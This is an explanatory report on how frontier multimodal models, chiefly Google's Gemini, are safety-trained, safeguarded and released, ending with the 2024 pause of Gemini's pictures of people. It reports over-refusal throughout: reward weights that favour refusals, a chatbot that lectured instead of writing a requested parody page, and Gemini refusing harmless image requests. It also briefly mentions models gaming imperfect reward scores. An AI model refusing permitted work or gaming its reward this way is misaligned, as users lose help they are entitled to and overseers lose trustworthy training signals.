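# Responsible deployment of frontier multimodal models: safety post-training and release through consumer and cloud services

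## How a multimodal model is trained for safety and put into products

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes in or produces more than one kind of data, such as text, images, audio and video. Most frontier models (the most capable of their time) released since 2023 are multimodal, including Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT models, xAI's Grok and Anthropic's Claude. People use them through chat apps, and businesses build them into their own products.

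To release such a model responsibly, a developer has to train it to respond well to people, which includes declining some requests. The developer also has to decide who can use the model, through which product, and with what protections.

### Taking in and producing

A model can understand images without being able to make them. Gemini 3 Pro accepts text, images, audio and video but produces only text, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025). (A model card is a public document that describes a model's training, tests, limits and safeguards.) It can describe a photograph, for example, but can't edit the photograph to replace someone's face.

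In *Gemini* (2023), Google's Gemini team described training its first models on text, images, audio and video together, with video fed in as a series of still frames. Language models work on tokens, small units of data that are usually fragments of words. The Gemini models could also produce images, using tokens that stood for pieces of a picture.

One brand name can therefore cover several different models. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page had separate entries for general Gemini models, for Gemini models that handle images or speech, and for dedicated music and video generators. A good safety result for a model that interprets images is no evidence about the safety of an image generator with the same brand name.

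### Post-training, step by step

Training starts with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of data. The resulting model has learned a great deal but is a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, explains that such a model, when asked for the capital of France, might continue with more questions about capitals instead of answering. Further training, called post-training, teaches the model to answer, and most of a developer's safety training happens at this stage.

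The basic method goes back to InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Developers have added a lot since then, but they still follow the same main steps.

**Collecting prompts.** Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from customers trying earlier models on OpenAI's test page. They accepted at most 200 from each user and removed personal details from the training set. For the first models, they had contractors write prompts because customers rarely typed plain instructions. The choice of prompts matters for safety because a model isn't directly trained on situations missing from the set. For a multimodal model, the set must also include pictures and recordings. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, from August 2025, lists multimodal data with paired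 instructions and responses.

In **supervised fine-tuning (SFT)**, people write the responses they would like to see, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. InstructGPT's SFT set had about 13,000 prompts, and a team of 40 contractors did the labelling. For safety training, the examples pair harmful requests with refusals. They also need to pair harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill a process on a computer, with proper answers. Otherwise, the model may learn to refuse anything with a frightening word in it. Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal.

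**Training a reward model.** It is easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a perfect one. So the model produces several responses to the same prompt and a person ranks them. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to give each response a score $r$ that agrees with the rankings. InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts for this step. For each pair of responses, training tries to make the following loss small:

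$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between two scores into a probability. Suppose the reward model gives one response 2.0 and another 0.5. The gap is 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, so these scores imply an 82% chance that a person prefers the first response. If the person did prefer it, the loss is 0.20 and training changes the scores little. If the person chose the other response, the loss is 1.70, and training pushes the scores toward that choice about four and a half times as hard as in the first case.

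The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would imply the same 82%. The assumption behind the formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, also underlies the Elo ratings of chess players, as *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) notes. Like an Elo rating, a reward score is purely relative. A high score means that people like the labellers would probably prefer the response to the alternatives, but the response may still be unsafe.

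**Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).** Now the model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT used another 31,000 prompts here, with no human labels at all. The danger is that the model finds answers that score well for bad reasons, since the reward model is only an imitation of human judgement. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting model:

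$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the copy it started from. The KL term measures how much the two models differ in the responses they are likely to give, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point. For example, if $\beta = 0.1$ and the model has become 100 times as likely to give a response, the penalty on that response is $0.1 \times \ln 100$, or about 0.46 points of reward. A shift that large is worthwhile only if the reward model scores the response highly enough to offset the penalty.

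The penalty limits the damage from a bad reward model but doesn't fix it. If labellers always rank a refusal above a slightly risky answer, the reward model will learn to score refusals highly, and RLHF will produce a model that refuses often. Lambert treats over-refusal as a case of over-optimisation, which means optimising too far against an imperfect score.

InstructGPT was trained to produce outputs that labellers prefer, and OpenAI's labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. Safety improved less. When instructed to be respectful, the InstructGPT models produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but Ouyang and colleagues found no significant improvement on two tests of social bias. They also acknowledged that the method fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their own labellers and researchers, rather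 than to human values in general.

**Feedback from AI.** Human comparisons are slow and expensive, and they expose people to abusive prompts, so developers now use models for much of the judging. They write principles in ordinary language, such as a rule against helping anyone build a weapon, and ask a model which of two responses fits the principles better. They then train the reward model on these choices, using the same loss as for human choices. A model can also criticise its own draft against a principle and rewrite it, producing a new SFT example. Anthropic introduced this approach in 2022 under the name Constitutional AI. Outsiders can read and dispute written principles more easily than thousands of private rankings. But if the judging model misinterprets a principle, it will repeat the error across many thousands of comparisons.

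Recent documents show that the mixture is now normal. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind lists SFT and "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback", where the critic is presumably another model. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes SFT followed by reinforcement learning on "human and synthetic reward signals". According to Lambert, leading models by 2026 go through many rounds of such training. They also get reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and code. A program cannot check whether a reply to a distressed teenager was good, so developers still depend on examples and judgements for that kind of behaviour.

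Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) appears to account for most of the safety behavior measured in Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Google DeepMind's interpretability team applied only SFT to pre-trained versions of both models and compared them with the finished products. The results were very close on unsafe answers, over-refusal, cheating on a programming task and several other measures. The team had not expected this and warned against applying the finding to other companies' models.

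Another reason for care is that SFT examples often come from models that have already had reinforcement learning. Lambert recounts that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, built a large SFT set for its R1 model this way. If some of Gemini's examples have a similar origin, the SFT-only versions inherited part of what reinforcement learning had taught their predecessors.

### What pictures and voices change

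The question "How much of this would I need?" is ordinary when it accompanies a photo of a tin of paint but alarming when it accompanies one of a bottle of pills, even though neither photo is harmful by itself. Developers therefore have to train and test models on combinations of text and images, which far outnumber the questions alone.

Safety improvements on text prompts do not automatically carry over to image prompts. When Google DeepMind compared Gemini 3 Pro with its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the automated safety measure improved by 10.4 percentage points for text prompts but worsened by 3.1 points for image prompts. Staff checked the flagged responses by hand and found that the losses were overwhelmingly false alarms or minor breaches. The results are therefore weak evidence that the newer model was more dangerous with images, but decent evidence that a single safety score would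 have hidden the difference between text and image results.

Generating images and audio raises a different problem because the output can reproduce a real person's face or voice. Instructions for making a poison do harm when a reader uses them, whereas a fake nude of a real woman harms her as soon as it circulates, even though she took no part in the conversation. The request may sound harmless, such as "change her outfit". Whether it is acceptable depends on who she is, how old she is and whether she agreed, and a model often cannot determine any of this from the image.

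Developers look for such weaknesses through red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) counts more than 350 exercises by one of the company's red teams in 2025, across text, audio, images and video. That count reflects the amount of testing but doesn't indicate how much the testers missed.

### Safeguards inside the model and around it

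Post-training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so every product that uses the model gets the effects of that training. The other safeguards, which Google calls "out-of-model mitigations", are separate from the model, and a developer can include them in one product but not another.

The lightest way to shape a model's behaviour is the system prompt, instructions that the developer places before the conversation and that the user normally does not see. It can supply the date, set a tone or correct an unwanted behaviour. According to the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), xAI added a system prompt on top of the model's safety training to reduce many of the unwanted behaviours it had tested for. A developer can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, whereas retraining takes far longer. But the prompt works only to the extent that the model follows it, and a determined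 user can sometimes get the model to ignore it.

A safety filter is a classifier or rule, separate from the model, that blocks a request before the model answers or blocks the response before the user sees it. It can therefore work even when the model fails to refuse a harmful request. For an image generator, the filter can inspect the finished picture. Some newer filters are less separate from the model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) studies how to detect harmful requests with probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity as it processes a prompt but leave the model unchanged.

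In account enforcement, the developer monitors how people use the product over time and warns, limits or bans those who abuse it. Google uses both automated systems and human reviewers to spot misuse of its consumer products. Such monitoring can catch someone who splits a harmful project into many innocent-looking requests, though usually after some have gone through.

The last safeguard is provenance marking, which uses hidden watermarks or signed metadata to show that AI made or edited a file. This helps newspapers and platforms check suspicious videos. It does much less for a person shown in a fake nude, who can be humiliated even when viewers know the image is fake.

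Developers combine these layers because each one sometimes fails. The International AI Safety Report (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this strategy "defence-in-depth". If a model wrongly answers one harmful request in ten and a filter misses one in ten, together they should let through only one in a hundred, provided their failures are independent. Often they won't be, since a harmful question disguised as fiction, for example, may well get past both.

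By October 2026, the contents pages of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) listed trusted access alongside model training, safeguards that act while the model runs, and account enforcement. Under trusted access, organisations vetted by the developer get earlier or less restricted use of a model, so choosing the users has become a safeguard too.

### Access channels and release labels

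People reach a model through three main channels. In a consumer app, such as ChatGPT or the Gemini app, the model's developer controls almost everything, including the system prompt, the filters, the age limits and the buttons. An application programming interface (API) lets a programmer's own software send requests to the model and receive responses. The programmer usually writes the system prompt, and the model's developer may never know who the final user is. A cloud platform offers similar access as part of a larger business service, with company contracts and administrative controls.

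Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro through all three, and also through Google's search engine and a coding tool. The Gemini API and the cloud platform had separate terms. For the first Gemini models, Google produced two post-trained versions, one for its chat app and one for developers.

The channel affects who makes the safety decisions. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* guide describes some filters that customers cannot change and others whose thresholds they can set. It also suggests using a second Gemini model as an extra check on difficult cases. A hospital and a games studio may reasonably want different settings. Because settings can differ, a test of the app shows only part of how the same model will behave elsewhere, so it is worth testing more than one channel. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports tests of both the Grok website and the Grok API.

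Developers also label models by how finished they are. "Experimental" usually means an early version that the company may change or withdraw. "Preview" means a version closer to the final product, but without a full guarantee of stability. "General availability" means the developer supports the model for regular business use. Not every model goes through all three stages. According to Google DeepMind, Google released Gemini 2.0 Pro only as an experimental model.

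These labels describe a product's maturity, and even a preview can be open to anyone with an account. A label can still affect when safety information is published, because a company may tie the release of its documentation to a product's status. In 2025, Fortune reported that Google would publish a more detailed technical report on Gemini 2.5 Pro once the final version was fully available.

A staged release limits the audience by opening a model, or one of its abilities, to one group of users after another. The groups can be defined by country or profession. Google phases its global expansion to leave time for work on different languages and regions, and in 2026 it offered Gemini 4 Argon to security defenders before paying users.

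### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. To set one, the company identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum abilities it would need to do so. The April 2026 version added a lower tier, tracked capability levels, for risks that are significant but less than severe.

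Because a model may improve between assessments, Google also sets alert thresholds, which a model is meant to reach before it reaches a critical level. In tests of hacking skill, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set, but it solved none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. These results met the alert threshold, but Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the critical level.

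Companies differ in what they count as grounds for action. Anthropic's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* quotes Anthropic as reporting that, for one model, it was "unable to rule out" the need for stronger safeguards. Acting on such doubt requires much less evidence than waiting for proof of danger, and it is probably the better standard when the test is this hard to run.

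Google's framework allows it to release a model that has reached a critical level if it judges that safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level. One factor is what other public models with few safeguards can already do. This is reasonable, because holding back a model prevents little harm if an equally capable one is available elsewhere, but it also means that one careless developer can lower the safety standard for everyone else.

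Thresholds cover only a narrow range of harms. Google's misuse thresholds cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. An image model that generates fake nudes of a classmate crosses none of them, so ordinary content rules and the safeguards that enforce them have to prevent this.

Google assesses a new frontier model against its critical levels before the first release outside the company. It assesses later versions only if their abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier judgement. It may skip the assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a small number of trusted testers, if the responsible internal body accepts the remaining risk.

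## Gemini 1.0, 2023 to 2024: one base model, two post-trained versions

Google announced Gemini 1.0 on 6 December 2023 in three sizes. Ultra was the largest, Pro was cheaper and faster to run, and Nano was small enough for a phone. Google's technical report on the family describes the safety work, from written policies to finished products, mostly without numbers.

### Pro at once, Ultra two months later

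Google immediately added Pro to Bard, its chat service. At first it accepted only text prompts and was available in English in more than 170 countries, with Europe and other kinds of input to follow, according to Google's *Bard gets its biggest upgrade yet with Gemini*. On 13 December, developers and businesses got access to Pro through AI Studio, a free web tool for building prototypes, and Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for AI products.

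Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, explained in *Introducing Gemini* (2023) that Google was holding Ultra back to finish safety checks, including red teaming by outsiders, and to refine the model with more fine-tuning and RLHF. In the meantime, the company would offer Ultra to selected customers, developers, partners and safety experts. Axios' *Google shows off Gemini, its latest bid to keep pace with OpenAI* (2023) listed the delay as a caveat, under "Yes, but".

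On 8 February 2024, Google renamed Bard as Gemini and put Ultra into a paid tier called Gemini Advanced. The tier cost $19.99 a month after a two-month free trial and was available in English in more than 150 countries (Hsiao, 2024, *Bard becomes Gemini*). A week later, Pro became generally available on Vertex AI, but Ultra was open only to approved customers (Techzine, *Google offers more developers access to Gemini models*). Google described Ultra as generally available "via allowlist", though OODA Loop's *Google makes more Gemini models available to developers* (2024) remarked that general availability doesn't usually work that way.

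Anyone could pay $20 to chat with Ultra before most businesses could build on it. Safety could justify that order, because Google controls its own app and can fix a mistake there for every user at once, whereas a cloud customer might put Ultra behind almost any product. But Google didn't give this as its reason, and a shortage of computing capacity would explain an allowlist just as well.

The release label also affected who carried the legal risk. Google Cloud already protected customers against some copyright claims over the output of older models. It planned to extend that protection to the Gemini API only when the API became generally available.

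### Why Google made two versions

For both Pro and Ultra, Google post-trained one pre-trained model in two ways. The Apps version went into the chat service, and the API version went to AI Studio and Vertex AI. Google explains in *Gemini* that the two kinds of product had different requirements.

The Apps version is part of a larger system that connects it to tools such as Google Maps and Google Flights, and filters and ranks its replies before the user sees them. Google trained this version for long conversations, in which a person may change the subject or refer to something said earlier.

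The API version also has to work where there is no conversation. A programmer might use it to extract the date from each of 10,000 invoices. Opening a reply with a friendly sentence is pleasant in a chat, but it can break software that expects only a date.

These differences affected the training data. To teach the Apps version other languages, Google adapted English examples to local cultures, so a question about the US president could become one about Japan's prime minister. For the API version, it combined examples that people had written in other languages with machine translations. At least three people rated each translation, and Google kept it only if a majority judged it accurate. Staff also removed prompts that make little sense in translation, such as a request for a poem in iambic pentameter.

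Google applied the same general safety process to both versions. But it published no side-by-side comparison of how safely they behaved, so outsiders can't tell how much the results differed.

### Reviewing the model, then the product

Google DeepMind's Responsible Development and Innovation team assessed the risks of the API models, and the laboratory's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the team's work. Google's AI Principles team assessed the risks of products such as Gemini Advanced before launch.

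The model review covered what Gemini could do, whoever used it. It covered sexual, violent and hateful output, as well as surveillance, since a model that describes photographs and videos could help someone watch large numbers of people. It also covered environmental and economic effects.

The product reviews led to more specific measures. Google told Gemini Advanced users to double-check answers and, in the privacy notice, not to rely on them as medical, legal or financial advice. For the API version of Ultra, it ran extra safety tests on the kind of data businesses use. It also turned on safety filters by default, at thresholds Google Cloud chose, and added guidance on responsible use to the documentation.

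Google can rely on on-screen notices only where it controls the screen. A company that builds a homework helper on the API designs its own screen and may loosen some of the filters. The product review could therefore give API customers sensible defaults and advice, but much of the responsibility passed to them. The model card for Ultra, an appendix to *Gemini*, accordingly warns against using the model in any product without first assessing the risks of that use.

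The model review covered text, images and video as input, and text as output. It did not list audio input, which Gemini accepts, or image output, which Google demonstrated with Ultra. The model card lists text as the only output, so Google may not have planned to release Ultra's image generation. These reviews provide no evidence about the image generator in the Gemini app, which Google stopped from producing images of people in February 2024.

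### From a list of harms to training examples

The safety training used the standard steps of SFT, reward modelling and RLHF, but focused on prompts likely to draw a harmful answer from a model without safeguards. To cover these prompts broadly, Google listed about 20 types of harm based on its safety policies. The examples in *Gemini* include hate speech, unfounded medical advice and suggestions of dangerous behaviour.

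Google then produced queries for each type in three ways:

- Policy experts and engineers wrote queries based on failures they had seen in earlier models.
- Language models generated queries from a policy and a few keywords. For hate speech, the keywords might describe a particular group of people.
- Automated red teaming searched for queries that actually made the model break a policy.

The methods compensate for each other's weaknesses. Experts know what has gone wrong before, but they write queries slowly. A language model can write thousands of variations in an afternoon, though many will be alike or harmless. Automated red teaming finds queries that defeat the current model, including some that no expert would have thought of.

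Google used local experts to choose topics for the training examples because harms vary from place to place. For example, hate speech targets different groups in Japan than in the United States, so translating an American list would miss the groups targeted in Japan.

Google next needed good answers. People wrote some of them. For the rest, Google borrowed loosely from Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with written principles. Google put passages based on its own content policy into the prompt as a "constitution" and had a language model revise draft answers or choose the best of several. The passage depended on the type of harm. For elections and other disputed subjects, the passage included an instruction to stay neutral. Google used the finished answers as SFT examples.

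Keeping up with new kinds of harmful query was difficult because people invent them all the time, and a fix for one wording may not work on the next. Google found it worthwhile to have models reason step by step about the relevant policy concepts instead of learning from each harmful example separately. This should generalise better, since new kinds of query often violate existing policies, but Google published no test of how much it helped.

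For RLHF, staff selected queries and responses from observed failures and from the list of policies, and collected judgements about which responses were safer. They added these judgements to the data for the general reward model. The first version of *Gemini*, from December 2023, has more detail on how safety was weighed against everything else. Google trained a reward model with separate scores for helpfulness, factuality and safety, and combined them in a weighted sum:

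$$r = w_h r_h + w_f r_f + w_s r_s$$

The weights $w$ can change which answer training favours. Suppose two answers are equally factual and differ only in helpfulness and safety. A flat refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety, while a careful answer scores 0.8 and 0.9. With weights of 0.5 each, the careful answer scores higher overall, 0.85 to 0.55. With a weight of 0.1 on helpfulness and 0.9 on safety, the refusal scores higher, 0.91 to 0.89, and training will make the model more likely to refuse. Google didn't publish its weights, but it did stress the need to balance examples of "I cannot help with that" with examples of helpful answers.

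Google's showcase example illustrates how hard it is to balance safety and helpfulness. A user asked for help making a credible-looking web page stating that the Earth is flat. An older version of Bard, running on PaLM 2, wrote the page. The newer version, running on Gemini Pro, called the request "ethically questionable", recommended reliable sources, and advised the user to label the page clearly if it was satire. Google described the second reply as "safer and more helpful". It was probably safer, but it is hard to see how it was more helpful to someone making a parody, since it gave criticism and advice but didn't write the page.

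### Harm in the combination of picture and text

Google's most useful finding for multimodal safety was that text-only safety examples were "ineffective" against harmful queries that combined text and images, so it built SFT datasets specifically for such queries. It had also removed dangerous images and other high-risk material from the training data.

The testing sections of *Gemini* report that when Google first showed its models adversarial images with questions about them, the models could produce captions that broke its policies. Google then began dedicated work on multimodal safety and saw "notable improvements" in the latest Pro and Ultra models. It named two obstacles: finding images as varied as those users send, and building better tools to recognise and sort harmful combinations.

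Google didn't publish the experiment behind the finding. It gave no dataset size and no failure rate before or after adding the new data, so "ineffective" could mean that text examples did nothing or that they did too little. The direction of the result is still believable, because a model that learns from text to be careful when certain words appear could miss a request whose dangerous part is in a photograph and uses none of those words.

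Google gave no example of an image query from its safety training. In a hypothetical one, a user photographs a bottle of bleach and a bottle of ammonia cleaner and asks, "What's the best way to mix these?" Mixing them produces toxic gas.

The query belongs under "suggesting dangerous behaviour". A policy expert might write it after seeing an earlier model give mixing instructions for a similar photo. Following its recipe, Google would then give a language model a draft answer and a policy passage about physical danger, and have it rewrite the draft. One candidate answer might simply refuse. A better one would warn the user not to mix the products, explain why, and suggest using one at a time with a window open, since the user may only want to clean a bath.

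The photo, the question and the chosen answer make one SFT example. The photo is necessary because a text-only example that names bleach and ammonia would teach the model to be careful when those words appear in the text, and this user never typed them.

In the RLHF stage, raters would compare answers to such a query, and the reward model would learn to score the warning higher. Google used RLHF to improve the Apps version of Pro on image tasks in general, but it isn't clear whether it also used RLHF to make answers to image queries safer, because it describes a multimodal safety dataset only for SFT.

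Testers would then try photos and questions that were not in the model's training data, with the product's filters switched off, and human raters would judge the answers. The filters would return only in the finished product, as a second safeguard.

### What the image training did to quality

Teaching a model to handle pictures could make it worse at text. Google checked for this with blind comparisons, in which raters judged answers from two models, A and B, to the same prompt. It converted each rating to a score between −1.5 and 1.5, with positive scores favoring model A, and averaged the scores.

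For the Apps version of Pro, Google compared a model trained on text and images with an equivalent one trained on text alone. Raters saw practically no difference on text tasks (an average of +0.01±0.01), so the image data had not damaged the model's text answers.

The other comparison measured what RLHF added on image-understanding tasks. The Apps version of Pro with SFT and RLHF scored +0.223±0.06 against the same model with SFT only, about 15% of the highest possible score. If raters had always chosen the strongest verdict, that score would mean winning about 57% of comparisons and losing 43%. With milder verdicts, the same score would require a larger share of wins. On a different set of tasks, coding prompts, Gemini Advanced with Ultra beat the chat service with Pro by only 0.13±0.02.

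To check the API version, Google compared Ultra before and after SFT on six image benchmarks. The gains ranged from zero on questions about charts to 3.3 percentage points on questions about everyday photographs. Google thinks the model mostly got better at giving answers in the expected form, which would mean that SFT did little to improve its understanding of images.

These all measure quality. The gain of 0.223 does not show that the model is safer, because a model that raters prefer on ordinary pictures may still describe a harmful one.

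### Four kinds of evaluation

Google divided its testing into four kinds, which differ mainly in who runs the tests and what happens to the results.

Development evaluations run throughout training, and the team building the model can use the results to decide what to fix next. This makes them poor evidence for a launch decision, because a team that keeps working on the same test will eventually do well on it whether or not the model has become safer.

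Assurance evaluations are for the people who decide on the launch. A group outside the development team runs them at important milestones, using questions it keeps out of training. Developers hear only the general lessons, so they might learn that the model is weak on harassment without seeing the prompts that exposed the weakness.

In red teaming, specialist teams inside Google attack the model in a less scripted way. In external evaluations, independent experts look for problems that Google's own staff have missed.

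For content safety, Google tested the API models without the filters that would protect users in a product. This was the right way to judge the training itself, because a filter can hide a model's bad answers. A language model generated the text prompts, in 12 languages, from examples that people had collected and checked. For the image tests, experienced content moderators found the pictures and wrote the questions, and raters had daily limits on their time with harmful material. For video, Google drew on a group of more than 1,000 employees representing 39 countries and regions.

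*Gemini* reports its results mostly as descriptions. On text, violations had fallen over time, Pro and Ultra behaved similarly, and medical advice and harassment needed the most work. On video, the weak areas were hate and dangerous content, partly because the models hallucinated details about the videos.

Google reported an average score close to zero on one test of stereotypes with a scale from −1 to 1, meaning the answers neither reinforced stereotypes nor systematically reversed them. But Google noted that models were reaching nearly 99% accuracy on most such tests, so a good score was no longer very informative. The models had clearer weaknesses with images. They did worse on images from poorer regions and from outside North America and Europe, and they sometimes answered questions that a photo can't settle, such as how well educated someone is.

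Google also tested the models for abilities that could cause large-scale harm. Gemini Advanced and the API version of Ultra solved entry-level hacking challenges but struggled with ones that required longer planning. Domain experts rated the models' answers to 50 adversarial questions each on biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and the tests included more than 360 questions on chemical hazards. Google concluded that the models were unlikely to provide information leading to catastrophic harm. The tests predated its critical capability levels, and the report gives no threshold at which a result would have stopped the launch.

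### How many testers, and what they found

The red team's attackers ranged from someone with a few spare hours and no special skill to someone able to fine-tune a model. Simple attacks got early versions to comply with requests involving violence, self-harm and dangerous substances. Google used these findings to improve later models. In a more structured exercise, its testers found weaknesses in the API version of Ultra even with little effort, and a larger share of their attacks succeeded when they tried harder.

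Google tested Gemini Advanced separately as a product, with its filters on. A group of 164 Google testers from 65 offices in 24 countries submitted more than 1,400 queries or conversations. The geographical coverage is good, but fewer than nine per person isn't many for finding rare failures. Google also released the product to its staff, and tens of thousands of them produced 100,000 queries or conversations in the first 14 hours. Ordinary use on that scale can turn up problems that testers wouldn't think to look for, if someone reports them. Google collected a little over 190 survey responses from this trial.

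Larger safety evaluations produced more than 100,000 ratings across all policies. Each rating is one judgement about a response, so this isn't a count of conversations. Google didn't publish the share of ratings that found a violation, which readers would need to judge the product.

### What outside testers could do

In 2023, Google began working with a small set of independent groups. Their tests covered subjects including weapons of mass destruction, hacking, models that could copy themselves, and harms to society such as bias and misinformation. Google set the scope, but each group designed its own tests and wrote its own report. *Gemini* does not name the groups or summarise their findings.

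The groups had several weeks with a December 2023 copy of the API version of Ultra. Their access was "black-box", which means they could send prompts and read answers but had no access to the model's weights, the pre-trained model or the pre-training data. They could change settings such as how random the answers were, and could work through a chat window or send prompts in bulk through Vertex AI.

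Safety filters were on by default. Groups using the programming interface could turn some of them down or off, but Google wanted most of the testing done with filters on, to match what users experience. This is a fair test of the product but is less informative about the model, because when an attack fails, the tester may not know whether the model refused or a filter blocked it. Testing with filters on also can't show what would happen if a customer loosened them or an attacker bypassed them.

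These experts tested the API version of Ultra, but the first large group to get the model was subscribers, who used the Apps version. Google's outside tests of Gemini Advanced instead involved 120 "power users, key influencers, and thought-leaders", another 50 experienced users recruited through a supplier, and a group of security specialists. Ultra's knowledge of biology probably changed little between the two versions, since both came from the same pre-trained model, but the different post-training could have changed how readily it provided that knowledge.

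### No violation rates, and two versions of the report

Google reported that violations of its content policies fell "over time" but published no rates, so readers can't tell whether they fell from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, or how often images caused more problems than text. Violation rates depend on how hard the test prompts are, so a company that writes tougher tests will look worse. But Google could have published the rates with that explanation, just as it explained the limits of its bias tests.

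The later version of *Gemini* reports that training aimed at accuracy cut the API version of Pro's factual error rate on one test from 6.7% to 3.8%, with margins of error for both. When a question had no answer, the trained model's responses indicated this 69.3% of the time, up from 0% before the training. The December version of *Gemini* says the Responsibility and Safety Council set specific targets for areas such as child safety, but Google published neither the targets nor the results.

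That December version had only a short section on responsible deployment, and Google promised in a footnote to provide more detail before Ultra became generally available. The fuller version included much of that detail.

| Subject | December 2023 version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Post-trained models | One general recipe | Separate Apps and API versions |
| Sources of harmful queries | Experts and engineers; language models | The same, plus automated red teaming |
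| Safety for images with text | Little beyond a mention of multimodal training | Text-only examples failed; Google built new datasets |
| Outside testers | A general description | Length and type of access, and use of filters |
| Overall safety results | A comparison with PaLM 2 and a claim about text harms | Findings by type of input, in words |

The last row is a partial step backwards, because the later version left out two results that Google reported in December. Raters had judged Gemini Pro's responses safer than PaLM 2's in 68.5% of comparisons, and Google stated that its recipe had dealt with a majority of the text harms it had identified in Pro, with no noticeable loss of helpfulness. Neither result is a violation rate. The first is only a comparison, and "a majority" might mean 51% or 95%, but the results gave readers a rough idea of the size of the improvement.

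Google also changed some figures without changing the words around them. In the December version, it described the factual error rate as "halved" when it fell from 7.9% to 3.4%. The later version keeps that word, although its figures show a drop of about 43%.

Hsiao directed readers to the updated report in the same post that announced Ultra's release to subscribers. Subscribers could use the model that day, before outside experts had much chance to study the new material. Cloud customers on the allowlist got access a week after the extra detail came out.

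## Gemini's pictures of people, paused in February 2024

The pictures in Google's chat app came from a separate model, Imagen 2, which the Gemini 1.0 evaluations did not cover. Google added it to Bard on 1 February 2024, a week before renaming the service Gemini. Image generation was free and worked in English in most countries, according to Google's *Bard's latest updates*. From the first day, users could ask for pictures of people.

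Imagen 2 is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a picture that fits a text description. Google also offered it that day in Search, in an experimental tool called ImageFX, and on Vertex AI. Google's *New and better ways to create images with Imagen 2* reports extensive adversarial testing and red teaming, limits on violent and sexual output, and filters against pictures of named people.

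### What users found

Within three weeks, Gemini was generating historically inaccurate pictures of people. MobileSyrup (2024) reported that it drew racially diverse groups when users asked for Nazi-era German soldiers, and added non-white figures to pictures of the US Founding Fathers. It made similar errors with Vikings and the Pope.

Gemini also refused some requests. Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* gives the example of a glamour shot of a couple, which Gemini would generate for a Chinese, Jewish or South African couple but not for a white one.

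On 21 February, Google conceded on X that the feature was "missing the mark", but defended the general aim of showing a wide range of people. The next day, it stopped Gemini from generating images of people. The pause applied to the Gemini app, and Google did not announce one for the other products that used Imagen 2.

On 23 February, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) explained what went wrong in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to avoid violent images, sexual images and depictions of real people. It had also tuned the feature to show a range of people when someone asked for, say, football players, but that tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range".

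The other fault was over-refusal. Raghavan wrote that "over time" the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and had mistaken harmless prompts for sensitive ones. The phrase "over time" is puzzling because a released model's weights don't change unless the developer changes them. Google may have updated the model, a filter or the instructions during those three weeks, or Raghavan may have meant the months before launch. Either way, running the same few hundred harmless prompts after every change should have exposed the problem.

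### How a product can rewrite a prompt

Many chat products have a language model expand a short request into a fuller description before passing it to the image model. For example, the language model might add a breed, a sunset and a wave to "a dog on a surfboard". This often improves the picture, but the user may never see the longer description.

A developer can use the same step to add variety. Image models learn from collections of pictures that are far from balanced. After OpenAI released its image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022, requests for chief executives usually produced white men, according to a news report collected by the AI Incident Database. That July, OpenAI began inserting words such as "Black" or "female" into prompts that described a person but did not specify race or gender. It did not show users the change. OpenAI's example of such a prompt was "firefighter", according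 to Maginative's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images*.

Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* gives another reason for varying the pictures, unrelated to training data. A chatbot often doesn't know who is using it or what kind of person they have in mind, so showing several different pictures gives it a better chance of satisfying them at the first attempt.

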